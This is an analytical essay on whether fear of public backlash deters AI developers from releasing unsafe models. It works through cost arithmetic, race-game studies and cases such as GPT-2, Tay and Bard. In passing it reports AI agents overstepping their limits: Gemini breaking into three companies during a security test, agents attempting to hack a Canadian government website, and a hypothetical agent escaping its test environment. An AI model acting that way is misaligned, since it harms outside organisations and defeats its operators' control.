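# Whether Expected Public Reaction to AI Incidents Deters Unsafe Deployment

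## Release decisions and the kinds of public reaction

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta build large AI models and decide who may use them and on what terms. An incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm, or acts outside what its operators authorised, and which outsiders could learn of. Examples include a chatbot misinforming a customer or a software agent breaking into another company's servers during a test. The public reaction may include customers leaving, reporters investigating, staff resigning, and governments fining the firm or writing new rules. Developers who expect this reaction might hold back a model that is not ready. This is called deterrence, when the expectation of bad consequences prevents an act. Whether it works on AI developers depends partly on what exactly they decide and partly on what the public can do to them.

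### What a developer decides

A developer first decides whether to give outsiders access to a model at all. It can keep the model for its own engineers, which is called internal deployment, offer it to everyone, or choose something in between. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises the researcher Irene Solaiman's gradient of these options, which runs from fully closed, through gradual release and access over the internet, to weights that anyone can download. (Weights are the numbers a model learns in training; anyone who has them and enough hardware can run the model.) In the middle of the gradient is what another researcher, Toby Shevlane, called structured access. The developer keeps the model on computers it controls and lets customers send requests through an interface, so it can monitor what they do and cut them off.

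In a staged release, the developer gives a few users access, watches what they do with the model, and then expands access. It also chooses safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitoring for misuse, and checks on customers' identities. Any of these safeguards could fail. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, an account of the prospectus Anthropic filed before selling shares to the public in 2026, reports that the company told investors that people could get around its filters and that it might disable them by accident. Anthropic also said that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release. The public reaction a developer expects could sway those decisions.

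Publishing a model's weights is the one release decision a developer cannot reverse. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the inability to rescind access and the inability to monitor use among the distinctive properties of open-weight models, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) concludes that the choice of release channel is therefore especially important. After release, the public can punish the developer but cannot make it recall the model, so any deterrent effect of public reaction has to come before release.

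A developer that keeps a model behind an interface can also decide later whether to withdraw it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, describes how a developer could do this by degrees. The developer can ban particular users, cap how much anyone uses the model, or forbid high-stakes uses. It can also remove abilities, for instance by filtering outputs or reducing how much text the model can handle at once. The most drastic steps are to pull the model from the market and even destroy it.

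### What waiting and withdrawing cost

Delaying a model is expensive. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It made $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone, or about $1.3 billion a week, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* by the blogger thezvi. A developer that delays a model can still sell its older ones, but it loses the growth the new model would have brought and the customers who switch to a rival in the meantime. Anthropic's third quarter may be an example of such a loss. Revenue grew 45% in three months, which thezvi considers disappointing. He blames a run of unpopular Claude models at a time when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive, while others attribute it to the season. Many of the bills are also fixed. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX's AI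 arm about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of it comes online.

A company that delays a model also risks its lead over competitors. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that when Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks in November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay substantial because only a few months often separate the leading American companies. Amodei had a reason to make the sacrifice sound large, but the gap he describes is real enough to worry any executive considering waiting alone.

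Withdrawing a model harms a developer differently, and *Deployment corrections* gives an early account of how. Products that other companies have built on the model break, which damages the developer's reputation with the people who trusted it. Revenue stops during the outage, and some customers switch permanently to a competitor. The developer may also face legal claims if its service contracts didn't give it the right to withdraw the model. O'Brien and colleagues add a coordination problem, in which a careful firm bears these losses while less careful firms take its customers. In their account, the less careful firms keep this advantage at least until one of them has a high-profile incident.

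They measured none of these costs, but they offer two cases. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica after three days because it made things up. Both were easy to withdraw, since hardly anyone depended on them. The authors worried that companies would be less willing to withdraw a model once customers had built it into their own products. If so, the expected public reaction influences companies most before release and in the first days after it, and less with every month of use.

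### Five channels of reaction

*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) gives a rough idea of how often anyone reacts to AI incidents. It used a language model to classify what happened after each of 1,060 incidents from AIAAIC, a volunteer-run public list. The model matched human coders on the type of response 87% of the time. The list covers everything from face recognition to deepfakes, so advanced chatbots and agents make up only part of it. It relies mostly on news reports, so the paper's percentages are shares of incidents that had already come to light, and the rate of reaction across all incidents is presumably lower.

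Customers and users can complain online within hours and at no cost. Switching to another developer takes longer, especially for a business that has written its software around one model, but it hurts the original developer far more. Anthropic gets a large part of its revenue from a small number of customers, including SpaceX and Microsoft, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, so losing even one could hurt it. Public outcry of any kind followed only 9% of the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied. Outcry can still work, as when the photo app FaceApp dropped its "hot" filter after users objected that it reinforced racist beauty standards.

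Reporters can put pressure on a developer by informing everyone else, though they impose no financial penalty themselves. Sometimes the prospect of a story is enough to make a developer act. In September 2026, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies during a security test that May, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model*. The inquiry came about four months after the break-ins, and the disclosure followed quickly. Coverage alone often changes little, though. The Rikers Island jail in New York kept using a violence-prediction system after ProPublica exposed problems with it.

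Investors in a listed company react within minutes of a market opening, and they do not always punish delay. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning it announced its training delay. The company was worth around $1.3 trillion at the time, so the gain was roughly $90 billion, more than ten times its revenue over six weeks. If the delay caused the rise, investors rewarded caution. But rumours had spread that same weekend that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption, which the company has not confirmed, and some investors may have bought shares for that reason. Investors can also discourage caution. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic's safety mission under new pressure* raises the possibility that analysts would judge the company slow and too safe if OpenAI released a stronger chatbot first.

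Staff matter more in AI than in most industries, because a developer has few employees and each supports a lot of income. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* puts the figure at about $6.6 million a year per employee at Anthropic. After a resignation, the damage to recruitment builds up over months, and the person who left can describe the company's habits with an authority no reporter has. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic over safety concerns, spoke to more than 100 protesters outside its San Francisco headquarters on the day its shares began trading in November 2026.

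Governments and courts can impose the heaviest costs. A regulator or minister can issue an order that takes effect at once. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce placed export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for every customer to comply, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions. Reuters names no incident behind the order, so the case shows how much a government order can do but not how readily an incident leads to one. Lawsuits are much slower. People or agencies sued after 17% of the incidents in the AIAAIC list, and few of those cases had reached an outcome when the researchers looked. Fines, bans and other penalties followed 11% of the incidents, and regulators or other government bodies imposed nearly all of them.

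### Other reasons to be careful

The expected reaction is the developer's estimate, before release, of how likely a public reaction is and how much it would harm the company. It is one of several factors that can lead a company to hold a model back.

A developer may also fear direct harm to itself. Thieves could steal the weights, or a misbehaving model could damage the company's own systems, and either would harm the company even if no outsider heard about it. Existing legal duties can also constrain a developer. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to obey an order, and it would have had to obey however popular the models were. The distinction between legal duties and public reaction can blur, because a new law is part of the public reaction when it passes and becomes an existing duty afterward. Finally, the people in charge may not want to hurt anyone.

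These look alike from outside because all of them can lead to the same announcement. The training delay of November 2026 is an example. Amodei said that no incident had prompted it and that the extra weeks were for making the weights harder to steal, which protects the company, and for improving the model's alignment (how well it follows human intentions), which protects everyone. But the announcement came eleven days after the stock-market debut and the protest, and not long after a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, had declared that Anthropic was not a safe lab. The blog post is consistent both with Amodei being sincere and with the company managing its reputation.

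Public statements do not settle whether fear of a backlash affects release decisions. Executives have reason to cite conscience rather than fear of bad headlines, while their critics tend to assume the worst. When Amodei called for mandatory testing of AI models in June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that he would be accused of trying to lock in his company's dominance or using frightening scenarios as marketing. Anthropic's prospectus is a little better as evidence, since it shows that the company has at least thought about a backlash. But companies going public commonly list every risk they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, so listing a risk does not show that it changed a release.

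What outsiders can see a company do is better evidence of its motives than what it says. A company that acts only from legal duty should relax its precautions when the duty ends, and Anthropic did put the two models back on sale once the restrictions were gone. A company worried about public reaction should take more care with a public product than with a model that only its own engineers use, while one concerned for others should be equally careful with both. That comparison requires information about internal use, which developers mostly keep to themselves.

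### Size and credibility

The expected cost of a public reaction is roughly its size multiplied by its credibility. Size is the cost to the developer if the reaction happens, including lost sales, fines, a lower share price and resignations. Credibility is how likely the developer thinks it is that the reaction will follow an incident and fall on the firm responsible. A $1 billion reaction with a one-in-ten chance of happening has an expected cost of $100 million, as does a $200 million reaction with an even chance.

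The threat of a public reaction is credible only if outsiders are likely to find out about an incident, trace it to the right company and act on it. Tracing is not always possible. Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, reported in September 2026 that agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website, but said it could not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI, although the tactics resembled those of OpenAI's agents. Suppose, purely for illustration, that half of all incidents come to light and that outsiders trace half of those to the company responsible. If regulators then penalise about one in ten of those traced, close to the share in the AIAAIC list, the chance of a penalty is 2.5%. At those odds, even a fine of $5 billion, which Facebook paid to the US Federal Trade Commission over the Cambridge Analytica scandal, has an expected cost of only $125 million.

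To deter unsafe deployment, public reaction also has to fall on the firm responsible. Anthropic told investors that an incident at any leading AI company could bring "public backlash, and sweeping regulatory responses" that hurt its own business. Such spillover onto firms that did nothing wrong increases the harm to the industry as a whole, but a company has less to gain from avoiding its own mistakes if it will suffer for a rival's anyway.

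Three questions remain open. The first is whether expecting a public reaction changes what developers decide or only how they explain it. The second is whether an advance demand, a call to stop or delay something before anyone has been harmed, works differently from anger over an event that has already happened. The third is whether the credibility of a reaction matters more than its size. Halving the probability of a reaction reduces the expected damage as much as halving its severity does, but the people who run AI companies may not weigh the two equally.

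## When an expected reaction changes the decision

A developer calculates the expected cost of the reaction to one incident by multiplying the reaction's size by its credibility. To decide whether to hold a model back, the developer also has to compare shipping now with shipping later, because waiting costs money too and a model tested for ten more weeks can still cause an incident.

### Deriving the condition

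If the developer ships now, there is some probability of an incident, some probability that a reaction follows and falls on this firm, and some cost if it does. The product of the three is the expected loss from shipping now. If the developer waits, the probability of an incident is lower and the other two numbers stay the same. Subtracting the second expected loss from the first gives what waiting saves:

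(incident probability if it ships now − incident probability if it waits) × probability that a reaction follows × cost of the reaction to this firm

The cost of waiting starts at once, while a lawsuit or a new law may come years after the incident. A firm that discounts future money at 10% a year counts a loss three years away at about three-quarters of its full amount. The expected reaction makes the developer wait only if the saving, discounted in this way, is greater than the cost of waiting.

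Suppose a developer believes its new model has a 10% chance of causing an incident if it ships today, and a 4% chance if it first spends ten weeks on more testing and better safeguards. It estimates a 30% chance that an incident would lead to a reaction, which would cost it $5 billion, and it does not discount future costs. Waiting would reduce the expected cost of a reaction by 0.06 × 0.3 × $5 billion, or $90 million. But waiting would also cost $200 million, so the developer ships today.

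The company would ship even if the ten-week delay removed all risk of an incident, because the delay would save only $150 million and cost $200 million. To change the decision, the public would have to be about 67% likely to react, or the reaction would have to cost about $11 billion. For a leading company, $200 million is a low figure for the cost of a delay. Anthropic took in about that much every day in the third quarter of 2026.

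An expected reaction too weak to justify the full ten-week delay can still justify a shorter one. In the example, a week of waiting costs $20 million and each percentage point off the incident probability is worth $15 million, so another week is justified if it removes more than about 1.3 points. If testers find the worst problems early, and the first two weeks remove three points, the developer should wait two weeks and then ship.

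*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) analyzes this kind of trade-off for models that are good at finding security holes. In its game, an AI company can give a new model to defenders (the people who patch software) some weeks before attackers can get it. The company's payoff is the defenders' welfare minus a fixed cost for each week it holds the model back from the public. As the weekly cost rises, the best head start shrinks. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to the stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the paper calculates a best head start of 24 weeks. That figure depends on the weekly cost, which was not measured but chosen from the range in which the best answer is neither immediate release nor the longest possible delay. The company in the game also cares about defenders for their own sake, and the game leaves out public reaction. A company that cared only about its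 reputation would face the same rising cost of delay with less benefit to offset it.

### Only the difference counts

The condition depends on how much waiting changes the probability of an incident, not on how high that probability is. Suppose the developer in the example had a far more dangerous model, with a 50% chance of an incident today and 44% after ten weeks. Its expected loss from public reaction would be $750 million if it shipped now, five times as much as before. But waiting would still save only $90 million, so it would still ship.

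So a public that punishes every incident alike rewards care only so far as care prevents incidents. If ten weeks of testing would not make an incident any less likely, the threat of a reaction gives no reason to do the testing, however frightening it is. (It might give the developer a reason to cancel the model altogether, which does bring the probability to zero, but the developer then loses everything the model would have earned.)

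The public can give developers a stronger incentive to wait if its reaction depends on how careful they were. Suppose outsiders are 30% likely to react against a developer that rushed but only 15% likely to react against one that waited the ten weeks. The expected loss from shipping now is still $150 million, but the loss after waiting falls to 0.04 × 0.15 × $5 billion, or $30 million. Waiting now saves $120 million instead of $90 million, so being more lenient toward careful developers increases the incentive to wait by a third. However, outsiders need to know what the developer did before release, and they usually have to rely on the developer to tell them.

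Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, modelled a public that reacts to AI makers' conduct without waiting for an incident. The makers choose between a safe product and an unsafe one that costs less to build. Some users decide whether to adopt a product by following a news outlet, which judges the maker correctly with some probability. Other users always adopt, never adopt, or follow an outlet that guesses.

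Their payoff table shows how a media outlet's accuracy affects the incentive to be safe. If the outlet is right 90% of the time, a safe maker wins 90% of its followers and an unsafe maker wins 10%, a gap of 80 points. If half of all users follow the outlet, the gap across the whole market is 40 points. Safety is then profitable as long as it costs less than 40% of what full adoption would bring in. If the outlet is right only half the time, the gap is zero because both kinds of maker lose half its followers. That is a severe punishment, but neither maker gains anything by being careful. In their simulations, safe products disappeared when the outlet was too unreliable, when following it cost users too much, or when safety cost makers too much.

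This model has no data behind it, and the developers in it learn by copying whoever earns more, which is not how a company decides on a release. But the point about random accusations doesn't depend on those details. If reporters treat every AI company as equally reckless, they could cost the industry a lot of money in lost customers and still leave each company's safety budget unchanged.

### When the loss falls on someone else

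The condition counts only the losses of the firm making the decision, but an incident usually harms others too, including the firm's customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which one company supplies AI to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the travel agency's reputation suffers. The paper assumes that the supplier bears no direct reputational loss or liability, because it doesn't control how the agencies further train and deploy the chatbot. The reaction then affects the supplier only indirectly, for instance if the agencies will pay less for access. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot under another company's brand, but much less so for an agent that breaks out of its maker's own test environment, because there is no other company to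 blame.

Spillover onto rivals, such as the effect of Volkswagen's emissions scandal on other German carmakers, is harder to reason about. It affects a developer's decision in three ways, all of which weaken deterrence.

Losses from rivals' incidents drop out of the condition. If a rival's model causes a scandal next month and the whole industry loses customers, the developer suffers the same loss whether it shipped its own model or waited. A developer can therefore greatly fear a public backlash against AI and still rationally make the same decision, because most of the backlash it fears would result from other developers' mistakes.

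The developer also ignores the harm its own incident does to rivals. Suppose that an incident in the example would cost other AI companies a total of $20 billion, on top of the $5 billion it costs the firm responsible. For the industry as a whole, waiting saves 0.06 × 0.3 × $25 billion, or $450 million, well above the $200 million it costs. The other companies would therefore be willing to pay the developer to wait. Unless they do, or find some other way to bind it, the developer weighs only its own saving of $90 million against the $200 million cost and ships.

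Finally, a rival's incident may cause the same reaction anyway. If there is already an even chance that a rival's incident will lead to a law restricting AI companies, the developer's precautions are half as likely to prevent that law, and the saving in the example falls from $90 million to $45 million. This applies only to reactions that happen once and affect every company. It doesn't apply to lawsuits, because a suit against one company doesn't stop victims from suing another.

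Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models an extreme case of this reasoning. Two rivals race to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work a person can. Whoever deploys first pays for the investment and, if the system is safe, takes the whole prize. If it is unsafe, both suffer the same disaster. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is worth 100, the investment costs 10, the system is 60% likely to be safe, and each side would lose 200 in a disaster.

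- Deploying first is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 − 10 = −30.
- Letting the rival deploy first is worth −0.4 × 200 = −80.

The firm expects to lose either way, but it loses less by going first. The expected loss from the disaster is 80 in both cases, so it doesn't affect the choice, and it still wouldn't if the disaster were ten times worse. Tan calls the range in which firms deploy at an expected loss the "suicide region", and shows that it grows as the disaster gets worse.

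Tan writes about catastrophe, but a public reaction that fell equally on every AI company would cancel in the same way. A loss that fell only on the deploying firm would still affect its decision. In this example, the firm would hold back if it faced a penalty of more than 125 for deploying a system that proved unsafe.

The result depends on the strong assumption that if one firm waits, its rival deploys immediately with the same chance of disaster. If waiting meant that nobody deployed, it would be worth zero, which is better than −30, and the prospect of disaster would deter both firms. Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff, in which holding fire preserves the peace. He also discusses a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which restraint by both sides is stable before the race begins, provided that the loss from a disaster would exceed the gain from going first. Real AI companies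 are somewhere in between. Their rivals are often months behind and may be more or less careful, so waiting postpones some of the risk.

Tan also claims that "warning shots", disasters short of the end of the world, will not slow the race because the winner still takes everything. That seems too strong. A warning shot could lead to penalties that fall on one firm, and his own model implies that such penalties would work.

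### The race game

Competition enters the condition through the cost of waiting, since the ground a developer loses by waiting depends on what its rivals do.

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) studies this with a game that several later papers reuse. Two teams race through development steps towards a large prize, which stands for dominance in some field of AI. At each step, each team plays either safe or unsafe.

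- A safe team pays a cost for its precautions and moves at normal speed.
- An unsafe team pays nothing and moves faster. In the authors' standard case it is 1.5 times as fast.
- At each step the teams also sell what they have built so far, and share that market in proportion to their speed.
- Outsiders may find out that a team is unsafe. When they do, nobody buys its product at that step, and a safe rival gets the whole market.
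- An unsafe team may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has won, including the prize. The more often it played unsafe, the likelier the disaster.

In the game, the chance of being found out represents the public reaction. Its effect is easiest to see in the earnings from a single step, leaving out the prize and the disaster and using the model's standard values of 4 for the market and 1 for the cost of precautions. If outsiders never find out, two safe teams earn 1 each and two unsafe teams earn 2 each. When the teams differ, the unsafe one earns 2.4 and the safe one 0.6, so a team earns more by playing unsafe whatever its rival does.

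If outsiders find out half the time, a team facing an unsafe rival earns 1.8 by playing safe and 1.5 by playing unsafe, because a safe team picks up the customers its rival loses. But a team facing a safe rival still earns slightly more by playing unsafe, 1.2 against 1.

The researchers then imagine a population of teams that copy whichever strategy earns more. Roughly, a strategy spreads if it earns more on average against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals. The outcome depends on the length of the race.

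In a short race, the prize is worth so much more than the market that the market can be ignored. For example, in a race of 100 steps for a prize of 10,000, the prize is worth 100 per step and the market only 4. A safe team wins half the prize on average against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team wins the whole prize against a safe rival and half on average against an unsafe one. It also finishes 1.5 times as fast, but it keeps its winnings only if it avoids disaster. Safe play therefore spreads only if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 − 1/(3 × 1.5), or about 78%. With five teams the figure is 94%, because it is more likely that at least one of them is playing unsafe.

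When the chance of disaster is above 33%, the teams themselves would be better off if everyone played safe, but unsafe play still spreads when that chance is between 33% and 78%.

The short-race formula doesn't include the chance of being found out, so public exposure has no effect in a short race. Han and colleagues found that this holds even if customers shun an unsafe team for many steps. In their game, exposure takes away a team's sales, which hardly matter next to such a large prize. A reaction that could take away the prize, such as a regulator barring the winning model from the market, would act like the disaster, and would likewise need a probability above 78% to make safe play spread.

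In a long race, the prize is so far off that sales matter more, and exposure has a strong effect. The table uses Han and colleagues' formulas, at their standard values, to give the chance of disaster above which teams that always play safe win out over teams that never do.

| Race | Chance of being found out at each step | Disaster risk needed for safe play to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Short, two teams | Any | 78% |
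| Short, five teams | Any | 94% |
| Long, two teams | 0% | 64% |
| Long, two teams | 25% | 40% |
| Long, two teams | 50% | None |
| Long, two teams, disaster ruins both | 0% | 74% |

In a long race, a public that catches unsafe teams half the time makes safe play spread even when unsafe play carries no risk of disaster. A public that shuns a team permanently after catching it once is more effective still, since this has the same effect as catching the team every time. The last row shows the spillover problem again. When a disaster caused by an unsafe team also ruins its safe rival, the safe team benefits less from its own care, and unsafe play survives at higher levels of risk.

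Whether today's AI companies are in a short race or a long one depends partly on what their executives believe. Anthropic's sales are already too large to ignore, which suggests a long race, in which losing customers hurts a company. But an executive who thinks decisive dominance is two years away may see those sales mainly as a way to pay for computers. The public has much less leverage over that executive than over one who expects a long race.

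The original game also assumes that every team competes equally with every other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) instead puts the teams in networks where a few have many competitors and most have few. In short races, this made safe play more common over a wide range of disaster risks. When the researchers forced the best-connected teams always to play safe, many others copied them. This is mildly encouraging, since it suggests that pressure on a few prominent companies could make many others safer too. However, the effect depends on well-connected teams earning more because they compete in more places. When the researchers divided each team's earnings by its number of competitors, the improvement almost disappeared.

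### People playing the race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 338 people online to play a version of the game in pairs, with each player acting as a company. Each race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average, and the winner got 100 units of the experiment's currency. Each round, players earned the amounts given above for a game in which nobody is found out. The only deterrent was that a winner who had played unsafe might lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds played unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

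Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people played unsafe, though the researchers had predicted it would. People in the 10% group, added later, played unsafe somewhat more often, but that difference was not significant from the second round on either. The rival's last move predicted people's choices better. Seeing the other player choose unsafe nearly doubled the odds of choosing unsafe in the next round, and players who had fallen behind took more risks than players who were ahead.

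The way the penalty worked may partly explain why players seemed not to respond to it. Against a rival who always plays safe, a player can win the race with one unsafe round out of nine. Even in the 90% group, that round carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, in return for 100 units instead of 50. A player deciding whether to take one more unsafe step should consider the extra risk from that step, which is small even though the overall threat looks large.

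The finding about rivals is exploratory. The researchers looked for it after their main predictions failed, and they warn that it doesn't prove one player's move caused the next. The players also weren't running companies with staff, lawyers and a reputation to lose. Still, the finding fits the theory. If a rival's carelessness means a developer has more to lose by waiting, one that was prepared to wait last month may not be after a competitor ships.

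### What the models leave out

All of these models treat a company as a single person weighing one set of gains and losses. In a real company, the head of product may have a quarterly sales target, while the lawyers and the press office have to deal with any public reaction. Waiting brings a certain loss to somebody this month, whereas a reaction is uncertain and may come after the people who approved the release have moved on. A manager may therefore discount later losses much more steeply than the firm does, and the decision depends on who takes part and who has the final say. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded its team working on controlling very powerful AI, after both of the team's leaders resigned. Tan cites this as evidence that AI companies are trading safety for speed. It is also an example of how people in the same company can disagree about the right trade.

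The example also leaves out optimism. People who have spent a year building something are not neutral judges of whether it is dangerous. If the managers believe that the incident probability is 5% today and 3% after ten weeks, when it is really 10% and 4%, they will think that waiting saves $30 million when it really saves $90 million. Even if the public's reaction doubled, they would still estimate the saving at less than the $90 million that waiting really saves at the original size.

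Tan models one type of optimism, a company's belief that it is safer than its rivals. In the two-rival example, suppose a company thinks its own system is 60% likely to be safe and its rival's only 40%. Letting the rival go first now looks worse by 40, because the company thinks a disaster would then be more likely, so the advantage of going first rises from 50 to 90. The advantage also grows with the size of the disaster, so the companies most worried about catastrophe have the most reason to hurry. Tan sees this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who have each justified building advanced AI partly by the danger of leaving it to others, though they can't all be right about being the safest.

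Most importantly, developers don't know their own incident probabilities. The example gives them as 10% and 4%, but nobody at an AI company has figures like that for a new model. A developer might think that ten weeks of testing would reduce the probability by anything from 1 to 15 percentage points. At $15 million a point, the saving is between $15 million and $225 million, so waiting could be a clear mistake or just about worthwhile. The finance department can estimate the cost of delay to the nearest week, and the company may well tend to give that firmer estimate more weight.

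Uncertainty can also be a reason to wait. In the standard theory of investment, which Tan reviews, a firm facing an irreversible choice should often hold off because it may learn something in the meantime. Ten weeks of testing might reveal that a model is much more dangerous than anyone thought, but a developer that has already published the weights can no longer withhold them. Competition reduces the value of learning, since a rival may ship before the results are in. A developer may also not want to know, because testing that finds a serious problem leaves a record, which could make the public reaction to a later incident much worse.

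## What developers have said and done when they expected a backlash

The evidence that an expected public reaction has changed a real release decision varies in quality. Some comes from statements companies make under a legal duty, such as a listed company's warnings to investors, which can lead to a lawsuit if they are false. Some comes from executives' remarks to their own staff, as relayed by reporters. The rest is inference by outsiders, who see a company hold a product back and guess why.

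The most reliable statements are the least informative about release decisions. Lawyers write investor warnings carefully, but the warnings describe risks to the business and rarely discuss whether to launch a particular model. A remark at a staff meeting may concern that decision, but the public hears it second-hand, and the speaker may want to make the company look good.

### GPT-2 and Tay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any text in fluent paragraphs, but withheld the full version, saying it was worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others and produce spam. It published a small version first, then larger ones, and released the full model that November.

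OpenAI volunteered its reasons for withholding the model, which concerned harm that other people might cause rather than damage to its own reputation. Critics in the field thought it was exaggerating the danger to get attention, so part of the public backlash was over its decision to withhold the model. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, helps explain this reaction. AI researchers are expected to publish the software behind their papers promptly so that others can check and build on it, and Shevlane found that people who tried to change this practice because of AI's risks met resistance from their colleagues. A developer in 2019 could therefore expect a backlash from its peers if it withheld a model, and from the wider public if it released one that someone misused.

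Staged release also depended on nobody else publishing an equivalent model. An undergraduate trained his own version of GPT-2 and decided not to release it, but other researchers published a replica in August 2019. When OpenAI released the full model, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. With its successor, GPT-3, OpenAI instead gave outsiders only structured access. This also let OpenAI charge for use, so the change is poor evidence that the company feared a backlash.

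Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the usual example of a company learning from a backlash. In 2016, Twitter users quickly got it to repeat offensive and racist statements. Axios' *In AI arms race, ethics may be the first casualty*, published a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, claimed that missteps like this had made large technology companies reluctant to release their most advanced AI. This is an outsider's inference about several companies. Microsoft itself launched another chatbot, Zo, before the end of 2016 and made it avoid subjects such as politics. The reaction to Tay seems to have affected what Microsoft's next chatbot would discuss more than whether the company released one.

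### Google before and after ChatGPT

The evidence about Google is better. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but did not release it to the general public. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google employees asked their managers whether the company had missed its chance. CNBC reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, told them that Google faced much more reputational risk than a startup if it gave people wrong information, and so had to move more conservatively.

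Dean helped make these decisions, and he named reputation as a reason to people who could have known if he was making it up. But he was responding to the suggestion that Google had been too slow, and it is more comfortable to say that the company was careful than that it was beaten. His remark is good evidence that reputation was one consideration, but much weaker evidence that it was the decisive one.

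Axios reported that many observers believed Google and Meta had tools at least as good as ChatGPT but had held them back for fear of causing offence or being sued. Yann LeCun, who was not a neutral judge because he was then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor, said that ChatGPT was "nothing revolutionary" and that other companies had matched it.

Google reportedly declared a "code red" to release AI products faster, and in February 2023, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared, it announced a chatbot called Bard. There is no reason to think that Google's chatbots had become much more truthful in those ten weeks, or that the public had become more forgiving of mistakes. But Google now risked losing users to ChatGPT if it waited. This fits the idea that a developer may hold a model back while it has little to lose by waiting, then release it when a competitor makes waiting riskier, even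 if it fears the public's reaction as much as before.

### Do firms with more to lose wait longer?

Axios attributed the difference between OpenAI and the tech giants to small companies having much less to lose, financially and in reputation. On this account, expecting a backlash restrains large companies but hardly affects newcomers.

Image generators seem to support this. OpenAI released Dall-E 2 with guardrails against abuse. A smaller competitor then released Stable Diffusion, a similar service with far fewer limits, which drew much of the attention. OpenAI was the established company in image generation but the newcomer in chatbots, and in both cases the smaller company was less cautious.

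Other cases do not fit this pattern well. Meta was one of the largest companies in the world when it released Galactica, the science chatbot it withdrew after three days, two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Microsoft was larger than Google and had already faced a backlash over its chatbot Tay, yet it added a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology to its Bing search engine in the same week that Google announced Bard.

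Microsoft's behaviour makes more sense if a company's caution depends on the business a product could damage, rather than on the company's size. Bing had a small share of the search market, so a chatbot that made things up would embarrass Microsoft without costing it much revenue. Google earned most of its money from search advertising and depended on people trusting its answers.

That dependence also gives Google a motive to delay that is unrelated to public reaction. A chatbot that answers a question directly might leave people with less reason to click on advertisements, so Google could have held back even a perfectly reliable one. Axios mentions the "innovator's dilemma", Clayton Christensen's theory that successful companies protect their existing business until a smaller rival overtakes them. Either this motive or concern for its reputation would explain why Google waited and why it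 stopped waiting after ChatGPT. Dean's remark favours the reputational explanation, but an executive is unlikely to tell his staff that the company delayed a product to protect its advertising.

A large company can also have more to lose by waiting. Anthropic is now one of the world's most valuable companies, but unlike Google in 2022, it gets nearly all its revenue from AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter. A six-month halt to releases would not cost Anthropic 80% of its sales, since some customers would presumably keep paying for the current models. But it would still hurt Anthropic far more than keeping LaMDA in the laboratory hurt Google, which lost no existing income by doing so.

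Firms with more to lose tend to wait longer only under two conditions: an incident could damage a business they already have, and they can manage without the new product in the meantime. The leading AI companies increasingly meet only the first condition.

### Safety policies and rivals

The same pressure from competitors appears in the companies' written safety policies, public documents in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what safeguards it will require before release. Such a policy can make the expected reaction stronger, because outsiders can accuse a company of breaking its word as well as of being careless.

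In April 2025 OpenAI revised its policy, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it might adjust its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the situation had really changed and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also committed to acknowledging the change publicly and keeping its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

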